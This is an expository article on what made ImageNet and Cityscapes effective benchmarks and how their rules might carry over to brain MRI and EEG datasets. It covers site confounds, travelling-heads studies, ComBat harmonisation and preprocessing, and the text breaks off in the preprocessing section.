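# ImageNet and Cityscapes as Models for Fair Benchmarks in Medical Imaging and Neuroimaging

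## The two benchmarks and the idea of a fair comparison

ImageNet and Cityscapes are public collections of labelled pictures that computer-vision researchers use to compare their methods. ImageNet contains photographs of animals, plants and everyday objects, and its best-known task is to name the object in each photograph. Cityscapes contains street scenes from a camera in a moving car, and its main task is to assign every pixel to a class such as road, person or sky. Because every group uses the same pictures and scoring rules, a reader can see which of two laboratories' methods did better. Researchers in other fields, including those who work with medical scans and brain recordings, have wanted the same kind of comparison.

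A dataset of this kind, together with its rules, makes a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists four parts. The first is the learning problem, which is what a model has to predict. The second is a standard dataset, split into one part for training the model (adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the known answers) and one for testing it. The third is a metric, which turns the model's predictions on the test data into a score, and the fourth is a public leaderboard, which ranks models by that score. The paper's simplest example is MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. The problem is to identify the digit in each image, the metric is the share of test images a model gets right, and current methods reach about 99.87%.

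For a model *f* and a test set *D* of images *x* with correct labels *y*, the score is an average error:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here ℓ measures how wrong the prediction for one image is. In plain classification it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Most people want to know the expected error, the average over unlimited new images of the same sort, rather than the error on those particular images. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let the test score estimate the expected error: the model is independent of the test images, the test images are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them.

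In a fair comparison of two models, *f* and *g*, the difference between their scores comes only from the methods. But one group may also score higher because it had easier images, prepared its images better (by cropping or rescaling them, for example), spent longer on tuning (trying many settings of the same method and keeping the best), or was lucky. A shared dataset removes the difference in images, but organisers need further rules to deal with preparation, tuning and luck.

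### Shared test data before ImageNet

In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) trace the practice to research in the early 1960s on machines that read handwriting. At Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, which gave them 1,800 characters on punch cards. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their own method of reading hand-printed characters. Highleyman and Kamentsky reproduced that method, ran it on their cards and got 19.6%. The gap could have come from the characters or from the reproduction, and nobody could tell which as long as each laboratory tested on private data. Highleyman then offered to mail the data to anyone for the cost of copying and shipping. Bledsoe later trained his method on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on characters from the other ten, which was probably the first documented split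 between training and test data.

The idea became policy in the late 1980s. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had spent heavily on artificial intelligence in the 1960s, got little for it and lost faith in the field. In 1986 one of its programme managers, Charles Wayne, revived the funding under what is known as the common task framework, which combined a precisely defined task, shared data, and scoring by a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An early product was TIMIT, a set of 6,300 spoken sentences from 630 people, first released on CD-ROM in December 1988 with separate training and test parts. Researchers complained at first that it was like "being in first grade again". According to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021), people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

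The framework gave funders a number they could trust, but only for one task. In 2006, for example, Netflix offered a million dollars for a system that predicted film ratings 10% better than its own. A team won in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms. The comparison was fair, but Netflix never put the winning system into service because the gain in accuracy did not justify the engineering.

PASCAL VOC, the direct forerunner of ImageNet in computer vision, was a yearly competition that ran from 2005 to 2012 and later covered 20 object classes, such as bicycles, cats and sofas. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues describe the procedure in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*. Entrants received labelled training images, software that computed the official metrics, and simple baseline methods. They then received unlabelled test images and had about three months to run their methods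 and submit the results to an evaluation server, which accepted one entry per method. The organisers ran one competition for models trained only on the supplied data and another for models trained on data from any source except the test images, so a group with a large private collection could not beat entrants who used only the supplied data simply by having more images.

### Building ImageNet and Cityscapes

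ImageNet is the name of both a database and a benchmark. The database contains photographs organized by WordNet, which groups English nouns by meaning and arranges the groups from general to specific. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 groups. The benchmark is the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), a competition that used a small part of the database and ran every year from 2010 to 2017. When researchers say they tested a model "on ImageNet", they usually mean the classification task from the 2012 competition.

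*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose the challenge's 1,000 classes. No class is a more general term for another, because if the list had both "dog" and "whippet", a photograph of a whippet would have two right answers. For the first competition, the organisers drew classes at random from the ImageNet database and removed obscure ones by hand. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, to test whether a model could distinguish things that look nearly alike. PASCAL VOC had only one class for dogs.

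To find pictures, the organisers queried several image search engines with the synonyms for each class. Search engines return a few hundred to a thousand results at most, so the organisers also used longer queries, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then compared the candidate images with a definition of the class and voted on whether each image showed it. At least ten workers voted on every image in a first sample from each class. An algorithm used their level of agreement to work out how many votes the remaining images needed, since it takes more votes to decide whether an image shows a Burmese cat than whether it shows a cat. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled the database over several years, and the organisers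 themselves counted few errors.

The training images came from the database. The organisers collected new images in the same way and divided them at random into a validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, and a test set. The version in use from 2012 to 2014 has 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 for each class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Competitors saw the test images without labels and could name up to five classes for each. If the right class was not among them, the answer counted as a "top-5 error".

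ImageNet's organisers filtered images from the web, whereas Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) recorded every image themselves for *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. The team, from the carmaker Daimler and three German research institutions, used a single camera system, a stereo pair behind the windscreen. It drove through 50 cities, most of them in Germany, in spring, summer and autumn, and recalibrated the cameras on site before each session. It deliberately left out heavy rain and snow because it thought such weather needed its own methods and datasets.

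The team picked 5,000 images by hand from several hundred thousand frames, covering 27 cities and choosing for variety in objects, backgrounds and layout. Annotators outlined everything in each image, working from back to front. Labelling and checking took more than an hour and a half per image, or at least 7,500 hours for the whole set. In the other 23 cities, the team took one image every 20 seconds or 20 metres, whichever came first, and gave annotators less than seven minutes for each. These 20,000 images have rough outlines and are used only as extra training data.

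Cityscapes has labels for 30 classes, but only 19 count towards the benchmark score because the others appear too rarely. The finely labelled images are split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. All images from a city are in the same split, and the team does not release the test labels. The main metric is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover.

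### What the two benchmarks changed

The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet competition was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Both winners fed hand-designed image features to a classifier. In 2012 the SuperVision team from the University of Toronto reached 16.4% with a deep convolutional neural network, a model that learns its own features from the pixels through many layers. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had 26.2%. In 2013 the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks, and the winner had 11.7%. The error almost halved in 2014 and fell to 3.57% in 2015, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka. The competition drew 21 teams in its first three years combined and 36 in 2014 alone. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, ImageNet continued to support real improvements in models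 for nearly a decade, despite enormous competitive pressure.

Those error rates don't quite form a single series, because the organisers changed 321 classes in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. The figures for the first three years therefore come from three different tests, and the classes and test images stayed the same only from 2012 to 2014. Comparisons within a single year are cleaner, but entries can still differ in their training data. The 15.3% often quoted for the 2012 winner was achieved with extra training images from the wider ImageNet database, while the result with the supplied data was 16.4%. In 2014 the organisers opened separate tracks for entries with outside data, much as PASCAL VOC had done.

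SuperVision's winning entry combined a network of 60 million parameters, a fast implementation on graphics processors and a new training technique, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The combination beat the other entries by about ten points, but the ranking could not show how much each ingredient contributed. Researchers had to find that out by changing one ingredient at a time.

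Cityscapes entered a smaller, less standardized field. Earlier street-scene datasets each came from one city. CamVid had about 700 labelled frames from Cambridge, Daimler Urban Segmentation had 500 from Heidelberg, and KITTI was recorded in Karlsruhe. KITTI had no official pixel labels, so several groups had separately labelled some of its frames, about 700 in total, and two papers reporting results on KITTI could have scored against different labels. Cityscapes gave everyone the same labels and the same data split. Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks the Cityscapes paper, by citations, as the fourth most influential from the 2016 CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. Citations are good evidence of use, but they cannot show whether people chose Cityscapes for its rules, its images or its relevance to self-driving cars.

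### Scans, subjects and sites

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio pulses to make pictures of soft tissue. Structural MRI produces a single three-dimensional picture of anatomy. Functional MRI records a series of coarser volumes, typically one every second or two, to track the changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve cell activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp hundreds of times a second and does not produce a picture in the ordinary sense. Researchers commonly count all three as neuroimaging. Medical imaging is a wider field that also includes X-rays, computed tomography, ultrasound and microscope slides.

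A voxel is a pixel in three dimensions. The structural scans in *Harnessing spatial homogeneity of neuroimaging data* (2020) measure 182 by 218 by 182 voxels, or a little over seven million values each. A subject is the person being scanned, and may contribute several scans. A site is the hospital or laboratory that does the scanning. A protocol is the type of measurement and the scanner's settings. The fluid around the same brain appears dark under a T1-weighted protocol and bright under a T2-weighted one.

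Sites use different scanners and protocols, which affect the images. The review *Structural neuroimaging as clinical predictor* (2018) notes that contrast can vary greatly between scanners, so a model's measured accuracy may hold only for scanners and settings like those in its training data. Web photographs also come from thousands of different cameras, but no ImageNet class comes from only one. In a medical dataset, a hospital that specialises in a disease may supply most of the patients who have it.

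The prediction tasks fall into two broad kinds. In classification, the model predicts one label for a whole scan, such as whether the person has Alzheimer's disease. This is the same kind of task as ImageNet, with a diagnosis in place of an object. In segmentation, the model labels each voxel to mark out an organ or a lesion (an area of damaged or abnormal tissue), which is the Cityscapes task in three dimensions. The best-known brain example is BraTS, a yearly challenge on outlining tumours.

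A scan with a diagnosis supplies one label, while a scan with an outlined tumour supplies millions of voxel labels. Neighbouring voxels in one brain are very alike, so these labels provide less information than the same number of independent labels would. Cordts and colleagues make the same point about their own coarse pixel labels, which they call "individual (but correlated)" training samples. For estimating how a model will do on the next patient, the number of subjects matters more than the number of voxels, and the number of sites may matter as much as the number of subjects.

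By that measure the medical datasets are small. *Harnessing spatial homogeneity of neuroimaging data* used 969 scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study with many sites, to separate patients from healthy people, and 1,854 scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to classify subjects by sex. Per class, ADNI is closer to ImageNet than the totals suggest, with an average of about 480 scans for each of its two classes, compared with 732 to 1,300 photographs for each of ImageNet's thousand. But a network trained on ImageNet learns edges, textures and shapes from all thousand classes that help it recognize each one, and training on two diagnoses provides no comparable benefit.

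Raw scans are no longer so scarce. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) uses 1,551,862 scans of 282,693 patients from the New York hospital system NYU Langone, and *A large-scale heterogeneous 3D magnetic resonance brain imaging dataset for self-supervised learning* (2025) presents a large public collection, FOMO260K. Both datasets are used for pretraining, in which a model learns general features before it is trained for a particular task. Neither provides a public download of scans from a million patients with agreed diagnoses. *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* (2025) lists differing protocols, inconsistent annotations, fragmented repositories and variable licences as the obstacles to combining public brain scans.

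Laboratory neuroscience has had similar problems, and Petersen's *Scoring the Brain* describes several projects that set out to copy ImageNet there. Jim DiCarlo, an MIT neuroscientist who leads one of them, complained of "no standardization of either data or models", which made it hard to know whether the field was progressing. Correct labels are also harder to get. Most people can confirm that a photograph shows a strawberry, but to confirm which electrical spikes in a recording came from which nerve cell, an experimenter has to record from inside the cell at the same time, and that works only for small numbers of cells.

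The history so far suggests that shared rules made it possible to rank methods, while size helped raise their accuracy. PASCAL VOC had shared data, withheld answers and common metrics, and it ranked methods well enough with 21,738 images in its last edition. The jump in accuracy came when similar rules were combined with over a million training images and processors fast enough to use them. Cityscapes suggests that a benchmark can succeed with less data, since it became a standard with 2,975 finely labelled training images, although many of its entrants started from networks already trained on ImageNet. Hospitals are unlikely to assemble labelled patients on ImageNet's scale soon, but they could adopt many of the rules now. Which properties of ImageNet and Cityscapes made them successful, and which of those can a dataset of patients have?

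## Controlled heterogeneity

Controlled heterogeneity means that the builders of a dataset choose which features of the images vary and which stay the same, and make sure that none of these features reveals the label. A dataset of street scenes might vary the city but keep the same camera, and a dataset of brain scans might vary the scanner but keep the same type of scan. In patient datasets, these features often do reveal the label. If every patient with a disease was scanned on one scanner and every healthy volunteer on another, a model could score well by recognizing the scanner.

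A dataset can be very large and still lack variety. *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* covers 54 public datasets with 538,031 subjects, of whom 500,000 are in UK Biobank (including participants who have not been scanned). The largest collections consist almost entirely of healthy or ageing people, while tumours, strokes and multiple sclerosis appear mostly in small ones. Adding more scans of healthy volunteers would not help compare methods for finding tumours.

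Larger datasets can also bring in uncontrolled variety. In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) gathered 478 studies that used machine learning to diagnose Alzheimer's disease or its early stages from brain images. Studies with more subjects tended to report lower accuracy, and Varoquaux and Cheplygina think the larger studies are closer to real clinical conditions. Publication bias may explain part of the trend, because small studies give noisier results and high scores are easier to publish.

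At the other extreme, a laboratory could use one scanner, one protocol and one kind of subject. Comparisons on such data would be fair, but the ranking of models might hold only for that scanner. A benchmark's data should vary enough for the ranking to hold on other data, with enough control that models can't exploit the variation.

### Variety in Cityscapes and ImageNet

Cordts and colleagues tightly controlled the variation in Cityscapes. They kept the camera the same, avoided the worst weather, and varied the city, season and scene. Because the same camera took every picture, a model could not learn anything useful from the camera's characteristics.

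The Cityscapes paper then checked that its scenes differed in layout. One control experiment found the most common class at each pixel position in the training labels and used the resulting map as the prediction for every test image. This map would do well if most streets had road at the bottom, sky at the top and buildings at the sides in the same places. It scored about 10% IoU, averaged over the classes.

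In another experiment, the team shrank the correct labelling of a test image by a factor of 128, found the training image whose shrunken labelling matched it best, and used that training image's full labelling as the prediction. This scored 21%. So even a method that had memorized the training set and had a rough sketch of the right answer would have failed, and entrants' models had to learn what cars and pavements look like. The experiments tested only layout, so they could not show whether a model would cope with snow or with cities far from Germany.

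The scenes were also crowded. An average finely labelled image contains 7.0 people and 11.8 vehicles, compared with 0.8 and 4.1 in KITTI.

ImageNet's organisers fixed the list of 1,000 classes and let nearly everything else vary, including the camera, lighting, angle and background. They could not control how people took the photographs, but they used several search engines and languages, so no single photographer or website was likely to supply a whole class.

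Russakovsky and colleagues described how the classes vary along eight dimensions. They computed three from the images: how large the object appears, how many copies of it there are, and how cluttered the picture is. For the other five, people rated each of the 1,000 classes. These measures show that the classes differ widely, which makes the task broad. They are less informative about variety within a class, which keeps a model from relying on incidental cues. If nearly all photographs of one bird had water behind it, a model could learn to recognise the water instead of the bird. In 2011 the organisers added a task in which a model also had to draw a box around the object, to test whether it had learned the object or its usual surroundings.

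### How a scanner can give away a diagnosis

A scanner's make, magnetic field strength and image reconstruction software all affect the scan, and matching the settings does not remove these effects. *A resource for development and comparison of multimodal brain 3 T MRI* (Warrington, Ntata et al., 2023) notes that each manufacturer implements a setting in its own way, so two scanners with the same settings can still produce different contrast and distortion.

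Hospitals also differ in whom they scan. *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* (Yamashita et al., 2019) distinguishes measurement bias, which comes from the scanner, from sampling bias, which comes from the hospital's choice of people. Its Japanese dataset has both. It includes 805 people from nine sites, with healthy volunteers from all nine, but all 49 people with autism came from one site and all 65 with obsessive-compulsive disorder came from one site. The team found that both biases were about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders.

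When both the scanner and the proportion of patients differ between sites, site becomes a confound. Suppose hospital A contributes 90 patients and 10 healthy controls to a dataset, and hospital B contributes 10 patients and 90 controls. A model that learns only to tell the two scanners apart could label everyone from A a patient and everyone from B a control, and be right 90% of the time. At hospital C, which has 50 of each and a scanner similar to A's, the same model would probably label everyone a patient and be right only half the time.

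| Hospital | Patients | Controls | Model's answer for everyone | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | patient | 90 of 100 |
| B | 10 | 90 | control | 90 of 100 |
| C | 50 | 50 | patient | 50 of 100 |

The model scores 90% on the dataset from hospitals A and B but 50%, or chance level, at the new hospital, C. Splitting the A and B data at random into training and test sets would not reveal this failure, because the test set would have the same link between scanner and diagnosis. Reporting accuracy separately for patients and controls would not reveal it either, since the model classifies 90% of each group correctly. A second model that uses anatomy and is 80% accurate at every hospital would rank below the first on a leaderboard built from A and B, but beat it by 30 points at C. Testing on a hospital that contributed no training data would have ranked the two models correctly.

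In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same experiment with real scans. They used two sites, Beijing and KKI, from ADHD-200, a set of functional MRI scans of people with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. They trained simple classifiers on the embeddings (lists of numbers) that SwiFT, a foundation model for functional MRI, produced from the scans. When the Beijing scans were all of healthy people and the KKI scans all of patients, the classifier separated "patients" from "controls" with 100% accuracy. It also got 100% with the groups swapped. When both sites included both groups, accuracy was 61%.

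Details other than the scanner can also hint at the diagnosis. Varoquaux and Cheplygina describe chest X-rays of collapsed lungs that show the drain doctors had already inserted as treatment, and photographs of skin lesions that show dermatologists' pen marks. In a well-known 2018 study, Zech and colleagues examined a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Pneumonia was much more common at one of the hospital systems in their data, and the model could identify which system an X-ray came from, so it could use the hospital system as a clue that would not help elsewhere.

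Segmentation benchmarks are less exposed to this problem. A scanner's signature runs through the whole scan, so a model can't use it to work out which voxels belong to a tumour, just as a model couldn't use the Cityscapes camera's signature to work out which pixels were cars. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, trained the last part of a segmentation network on brain scans from only two sites, and the network reached a Dice score of 0.84 on sites outside its training data. The reference labels came from SynthSeg, a labelling tool designed to cope with different scanners, so the score partly reflects that tool. Segmentation models can still do worse on an unfamiliar scanner, but a benchmark for diagnosis, with one label per scan, needs more care over where its scans come from.

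### The same people on several scanners

Researchers can separate the scanner's effect from differences between participants by scanning the same people at every site, which is called the travelling-heads design. Warrington and colleagues scanned 10 healthy volunteers, aged 24 to 48, on six scanners from the three main manufacturers (Siemens, Philips and GE) at five sites. Four of the volunteers also had five extra sessions each on a single scanner, which brought the total to 80 sessions and showed how much measurements vary when the person and scanner stay the same.

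From each session, the team computed hundreds of measurements, such as the volume of a brain region or the strength of the connection between two regions. It then compared how much these varied for one person on one scanner, for one person on different scanners, and between different people on one scanner. For some groups of measurements, the variation between scanners averaged about five times the variation within a scanner. In five of the 23 groups, the variation between scanners was larger than the variation between people. Overall, two sessions with the same person on different scanners could differ as much as two sessions with different people on the same scanner.

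Measurements of anatomy were the most consistent and those from functional MRI the least. The survey *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) attributes this partly to the very fast imaging method used in functional and diffusion scans, which is sensitive to unevenness in the magnetic field. Warrington and colleagues also found that connections between regions varied a lot on the same scanner, so new hardware doesn't explain all of the variation.

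*A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* (2025) extends the data to 20 people and more than 160 sessions, with each person scanned on six of eight scanners. The team has since scanned 11 of them at a UK Biobank centre in Stockport (*Proceedings for the Inaugural Meeting of the International Society for Tractography*, 2026), so researchers can relate UK Biobank's scans to those from ordinary clinical machines. The design is expensive, and the volunteers are few and healthy, so the data can show how scanners affect images of healthy brains but not whether they change how a disease looks.

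### Guessing where a scan came from

An easier test is to train a model to guess which dataset an image belongs to. If it can, the datasets have signatures that other models could exploit. Torralba and Efros introduced the test in 2011 and found that a classifier could easily tell collections of photographs apart. Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl brought it to brain imaging in 2021. They pooled 35,320 scans from 17 studies and could identify which study a scan came from 71.5% of the time, as Rahbar reports. Guessing uniformly at random would be right about 6% of the time.

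Several groups repeated the test in 2026 on foundation models, training a simple classifier on the output of an unchanged pretrained model. Tao and colleagues used BrainLM, another foundation model for functional MRI, on ADHD-200, which has nine sites. Their classifier identified the site correctly 94% of the time and the diagnosis 67% of the time. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) tested five EEG models. For every model, a classifier could tell the datasets apart perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 (guessing scores 0.5). When Zare shuffled the dataset labels as a check, the AUROC fell to about 0.5. Zare notes that the result shows only that the datasets differ, not whether equipment, geography or the people caused the difference.

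Rahbar's experiments suggest that pretraining did not teach these models to recognize sites. The experiments used structural scans of 546 people from six sites of ABIDE, a collection of brain scans from autism studies, and scored each classifier on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. The site score was 0.95 for a model pretrained on brain scans and 0.96 for an identical untrained network with random weights. Rahbar then shrank each scan to a cube 12 voxels wide, or 1,728 numbers, and gave it directly to the classifier, which scored 0.95 for site but only 0.33 for sex. Adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis barely changed the site scores, though differences Rahbar had no record of, such as how much people moved in the scanner, could still have contributed.

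So the signature is in the scans, and it is coarse enough to survive almost any processing. Benchmark organisers therefore can't assume that models won't pick it up.

A model that can recognize the site might still ignore it in other tasks. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, tested this with 4,167 scans from 17 public datasets and eight ways of turning a scan into a list of numbers, including four foundation models. Classifiers had the deliberately easy task of identifying the type of MRI scan, such as T1-weighted or T2-weighted. Their accuracy was 84% to 97% within a single dataset, but 44% to 72% when they were trained on 16 datasets and tested on the seventeenth. Guessing would give 25%. Classifiers could also identify the source dataset with 84% to 95% accuracy.

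But the two results were largely unrelated. The foundation model 3DINO was the best of the eight both at revealing the source dataset and at recognizing the scan type in a new one. Each scan's list of numbers is a point in a space with many dimensions. Luu and Tuchinov trace the failure to the direction from the T2-weighted scans to the T1-weighted ones in that space, which differs between datasets, so a boundary that works in one is wrong in another. The more the directions agreed across datasets, the better the classifiers did on a new one.

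A site signature's effect on a benchmark therefore depends on whether the site predicts the label. If it does, a model can score well by recognizing the site, which makes the ranking unreliable. If it doesn't, the signature alone does no harm, but models may still fail on new data for other reasons, which dataset-guessing tests won't detect.

### Harmonisation

If scanners leave traces, perhaps someone can remove them after the scan. The standard tool is ComBat, which Johnson, Li and Rabinovic developed in 2007 to combine batches of gene measurements and Fortin and colleagues later adapted for brain imaging. ComBat works on measurements taken from scans. For measurement *v* (the thickness of one region of the cortex, for example) of person *j* at site *i*, it assumes

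$$y_{ijv} = \alpha_v + X_{ij}^{\top}\beta_v + \gamma_{iv} + \delta_{iv}\,\varepsilon_{ijv}$$

Here α is the overall average, *X* holds known facts about the person, such as age and sex, and β is the effect of those facts. The site enters in two places: γ shifts all its values up or down, and δ stretches or squeezes them. The last term, ε, is what remains, including everything individual about the person. ComBat estimates each of these, takes out the shift and the stretch, and puts the rest back:

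$$y^{*}_{ijv} = \frac{y_{ijv} - \hat\alpha_v - X_{ij}^{\top}\hat\beta_v - \hat\gamma_{iv}}{\hat\delta_{iv}} + \hat\alpha_v + X_{ij}^{\top}\hat\beta_v$$

A site with only a few people gives poor estimates of γ and δ. ComBat stabilizes them by pooling information across all the measurements from that site.

One objection to ComBat is that it can remove biological differences. Suppose hospitals A and B have identical scanners, and some brain structure has a volume of 3.0 millilitres in patients and 3.5 in controls. Because A has mostly patients, its average is 3.05, while B's is 3.45. Without diagnosis as a covariate, ComBat treats the whole 0.4 difference as a site effect, and raises A's values and lowers B's by about 0.2 each. Patients now average 3.16 and controls 3.34, so the true difference of 0.5 has shrunk to 0.18.

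Including the diagnosis in *X* fixes this, because ComBat can then use the 10 controls at A and the 10 patients at B to separate the effects of illness and site. This is hard to do in a benchmark, because the diagnosis of the test subjects is what the models have to predict. If each hospital has only patients or only controls, no method can separate the two effects from the data alone.

ComBat can also leave some of the site signal in place. After Tao and colleagues applied it to BrainLM's output, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the site dropped from 94% to 29%, but a nonlinear classifier still reached 64%. Diagnostic accuracy hardly changed. Rahbar's simple classifier could no longer identify the site at all after ComBat, but predictions for people at new sites did not improve significantly.

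Warrington and colleagues tested ComBat on the travelling volunteers. It reduced the variation between scanners for every type of measurement they tried, though not to the level of repeat scans on one machine. But when they ranked the volunteers by a measurement such as volume, the rankings from different scanners agreed no better after ComBat than before. ComBat shifts and scales all the values from one scanner together, so volunteers nearly always keep their rank on that scanner. Better choices of image-processing software did improve the agreement between rankings.

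Stronger methods for removing site information can do more damage. Rahbar found the directions in a segmentation network's features that revealed the site and deleted them at all five stages of the network. Dice on unseen sites fell from 0.84 to 0.18. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.83, so the directions that carried site information must also have carried information about anatomy. Luu and Tuchinov tried four removal methods on each of their eight representations, and none of the 32 combinations significantly improved recognition of the scan type in a new dataset. Alignment, which matches each dataset's average and spread to the others, did improve sex prediction for the simplest representation.

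Harmonisation is most useful when sites differ by a simple shift and have a similar mix of people, but it can't fix a dataset in which site and diagnosis are confounded.

### Uniform scanning or clinical variety

Datasets can handle variation in acquisition in two ways. One is to try to keep acquisition uniform, as UK Biobank and ADNI do. UK Biobank scans its volunteers at dedicated centres under a single protocol, and ADNI gives standard protocols to its many sites. The other is to accept scans as hospitals produce them and balance the mix.

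Uniform protocols reduce the differences between scanners. *The efficacy of multisite MRI scanners for total brain volume measurements* (2026), a study in Saudi Arabia, reports that whole-brain and cortical volumes from 1.5 tesla and 3 tesla scanners agreed closely with standard protocols and the same software, although some deep structures still showed a consistent bias. But uniformity is hard to achieve across manufacturers. For a study of the effects of Covid-19 on the brain, a British team adapted UK Biobank's Siemens protocol to GE scanners, and acknowledged in *Reliability of multi-site UK Biobank MRI brain phenotypes* (2022) that it could not claim to have found the best match. Even identical equipment doesn't guarantee uniform data. The Beijing site in ADHD-200 collected its data in three batches with the same scanners and settings, yet Tao and colleagues found that the third batch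 differed from the other two in BrainLM's output.

Uniform data can also hide important differences between methods. *Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis* (2025) compares three models that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. When the same machine scanned a person twice, DeepBrainNet's two estimates had an agreement above 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Between a GE scanner and two others, its agreement fell to 0.63 and 0.61. Another model, brainageR, stayed above 0.93 across all three machines. A benchmark with one scanner would have made the two models look about equally reliable.

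Some evidence suggests that varied training data makes models more robust. *Scanner agnostic large-scale evaluation of MS lesion delineation tool for clinical MRI* (2023) describes a tool for outlining multiple sclerosis lesions. The developers trained it on six types of scanner, tested it on a seventh, and repeated this for each type. Leaving a scanner type out never made a significant difference, though a test with few patients can miss a real one. In Luu and Tuchinov's comparison, the two foundation models pretrained on many parts of the body and on both MRI and CT did best on new datasets, scoring 72% and 69%. Two models pretrained only on brains scored 50% and 55%, and an untrained network scored 49%. Breadth of training is a plausible explanation, but two models of each kind are too few to confirm it.

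More varied training data does not always improve accuracy. When Tao and colleagues trained on the Beijing and KKI sites together, accuracy on ADHD was 61%, below the 77% and 72% they got with each site alone. The percentages are consistent with test groups of only about 25 people per site, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but pooling clearly did not bring the gain one might expect.

Overall, the case for variety is stronger, at least for the test data, if the organisers balance it. A method meant for many hospitals has to work on many scanners, and a benchmark with one scanner can't show whether it does. Uniform collections such as UK Biobank remain valuable for studying small effects in healthy people, because differences between scanners could hide those effects.

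However, to get equal numbers of patients and controls at each hospital in the example, the organisers would have to discard 160 of the 200 people, keeping 20 from A and 20 from B. They would lose less data if they balanced only the test data and left the training data unbalanced. The model that recognized scanners would then score 50%, as it did at hospital C, and its developers would have a reason to fix it. Cityscapes didn't have this problem, since almost every street has road, cars and sky in it. A hospital can't choose its patients freely, so the organisers of a medical benchmark may have to recruit healthy controls at the specialist hospital that has the patients, and scan them on the same scanner in the same months.

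## Fixed preprocessing

Preprocessing is everything done to an image between its recording and its entry into the model. People who credit a benchmark's success to fixed preprocessing can mean three things. The organisers may have prepared the images once and given everyone the result. The entrants may all have voluntarily followed the same custom. Or each method's designers may have fixed their own preprocessing, which the benchmark scored along with the model. The difference matters for brain scans because a scan goes through many more steps than a photograph, and almost every step can remove information a model might have used.

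### Preparing street scenes and photographs

Cordts and colleagues did part of the preprocessing for Cityscapes themselves. A camera sensor records only one colour at each pixel, so they filled in the missing colours (debayering). They also warped each pair of stereo images so that matching points lay on the same row (rectification). The camera recorded 16 bits of brightness per pixel, but existing datasets used 8, so they compressed the range with a logarithmic curve and released both versions. Everyone who downloaded the 8-bit images started from the same pixels.

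The Cityscapes team let entrants decide how to resize the images. The two-megapixel images were too large for training VGG16, a standard network of the time, on any graphics processor then available. The team cut each image into two overlapping halves for its own experiments, while several outside groups shrank the images. Among the eight outside entries in the paper's first comparison, those that shrank the images less always scored higher. The two that used full-size images scored 67.1% and 66.4% IoU. Three entries at half size scored between 62.5% and 64.8%, one at a third scored 59.1%, and two at a quarter scored 57.0% and 56.1%.

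Shrinking probably caused part of that order. The organisers' own baseline, FCN-8s, dropped from 65.3% to 61.9% when they halved the images, probably because the network could no longer detect small objects in the input. Coarser output can't explain much of the drop, because the correct labels still score 97.2% when halved and enlarged again. The first Cityscapes ranking therefore partly reflected how much memory each method needed, but the organisers listed the shrinking factor beside every score, so readers could see this.

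ImageNet preprocessing depended much more on convention. The photographs came in many sizes, and the rules did not specify how to resize them. SuperVision, the 2012 winner, resized each photograph so that its shorter side was 256 pixels, cropped the central square, and trained on random 224-pixel squares from it and their mirror images. At test time it averaged its predictions over ten 224-pixel crops. Other groups copied the 224-pixel input, which became the usual size.

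Entrants were still free to do more, and this improved their results. A single copy of GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had a top-5 error of 10.07% with one crop per image and 7.89% with 144 crops. That improvement was larger than the gap between GoogLeNet's final entry and the runner-up, which was less than one percentage point.

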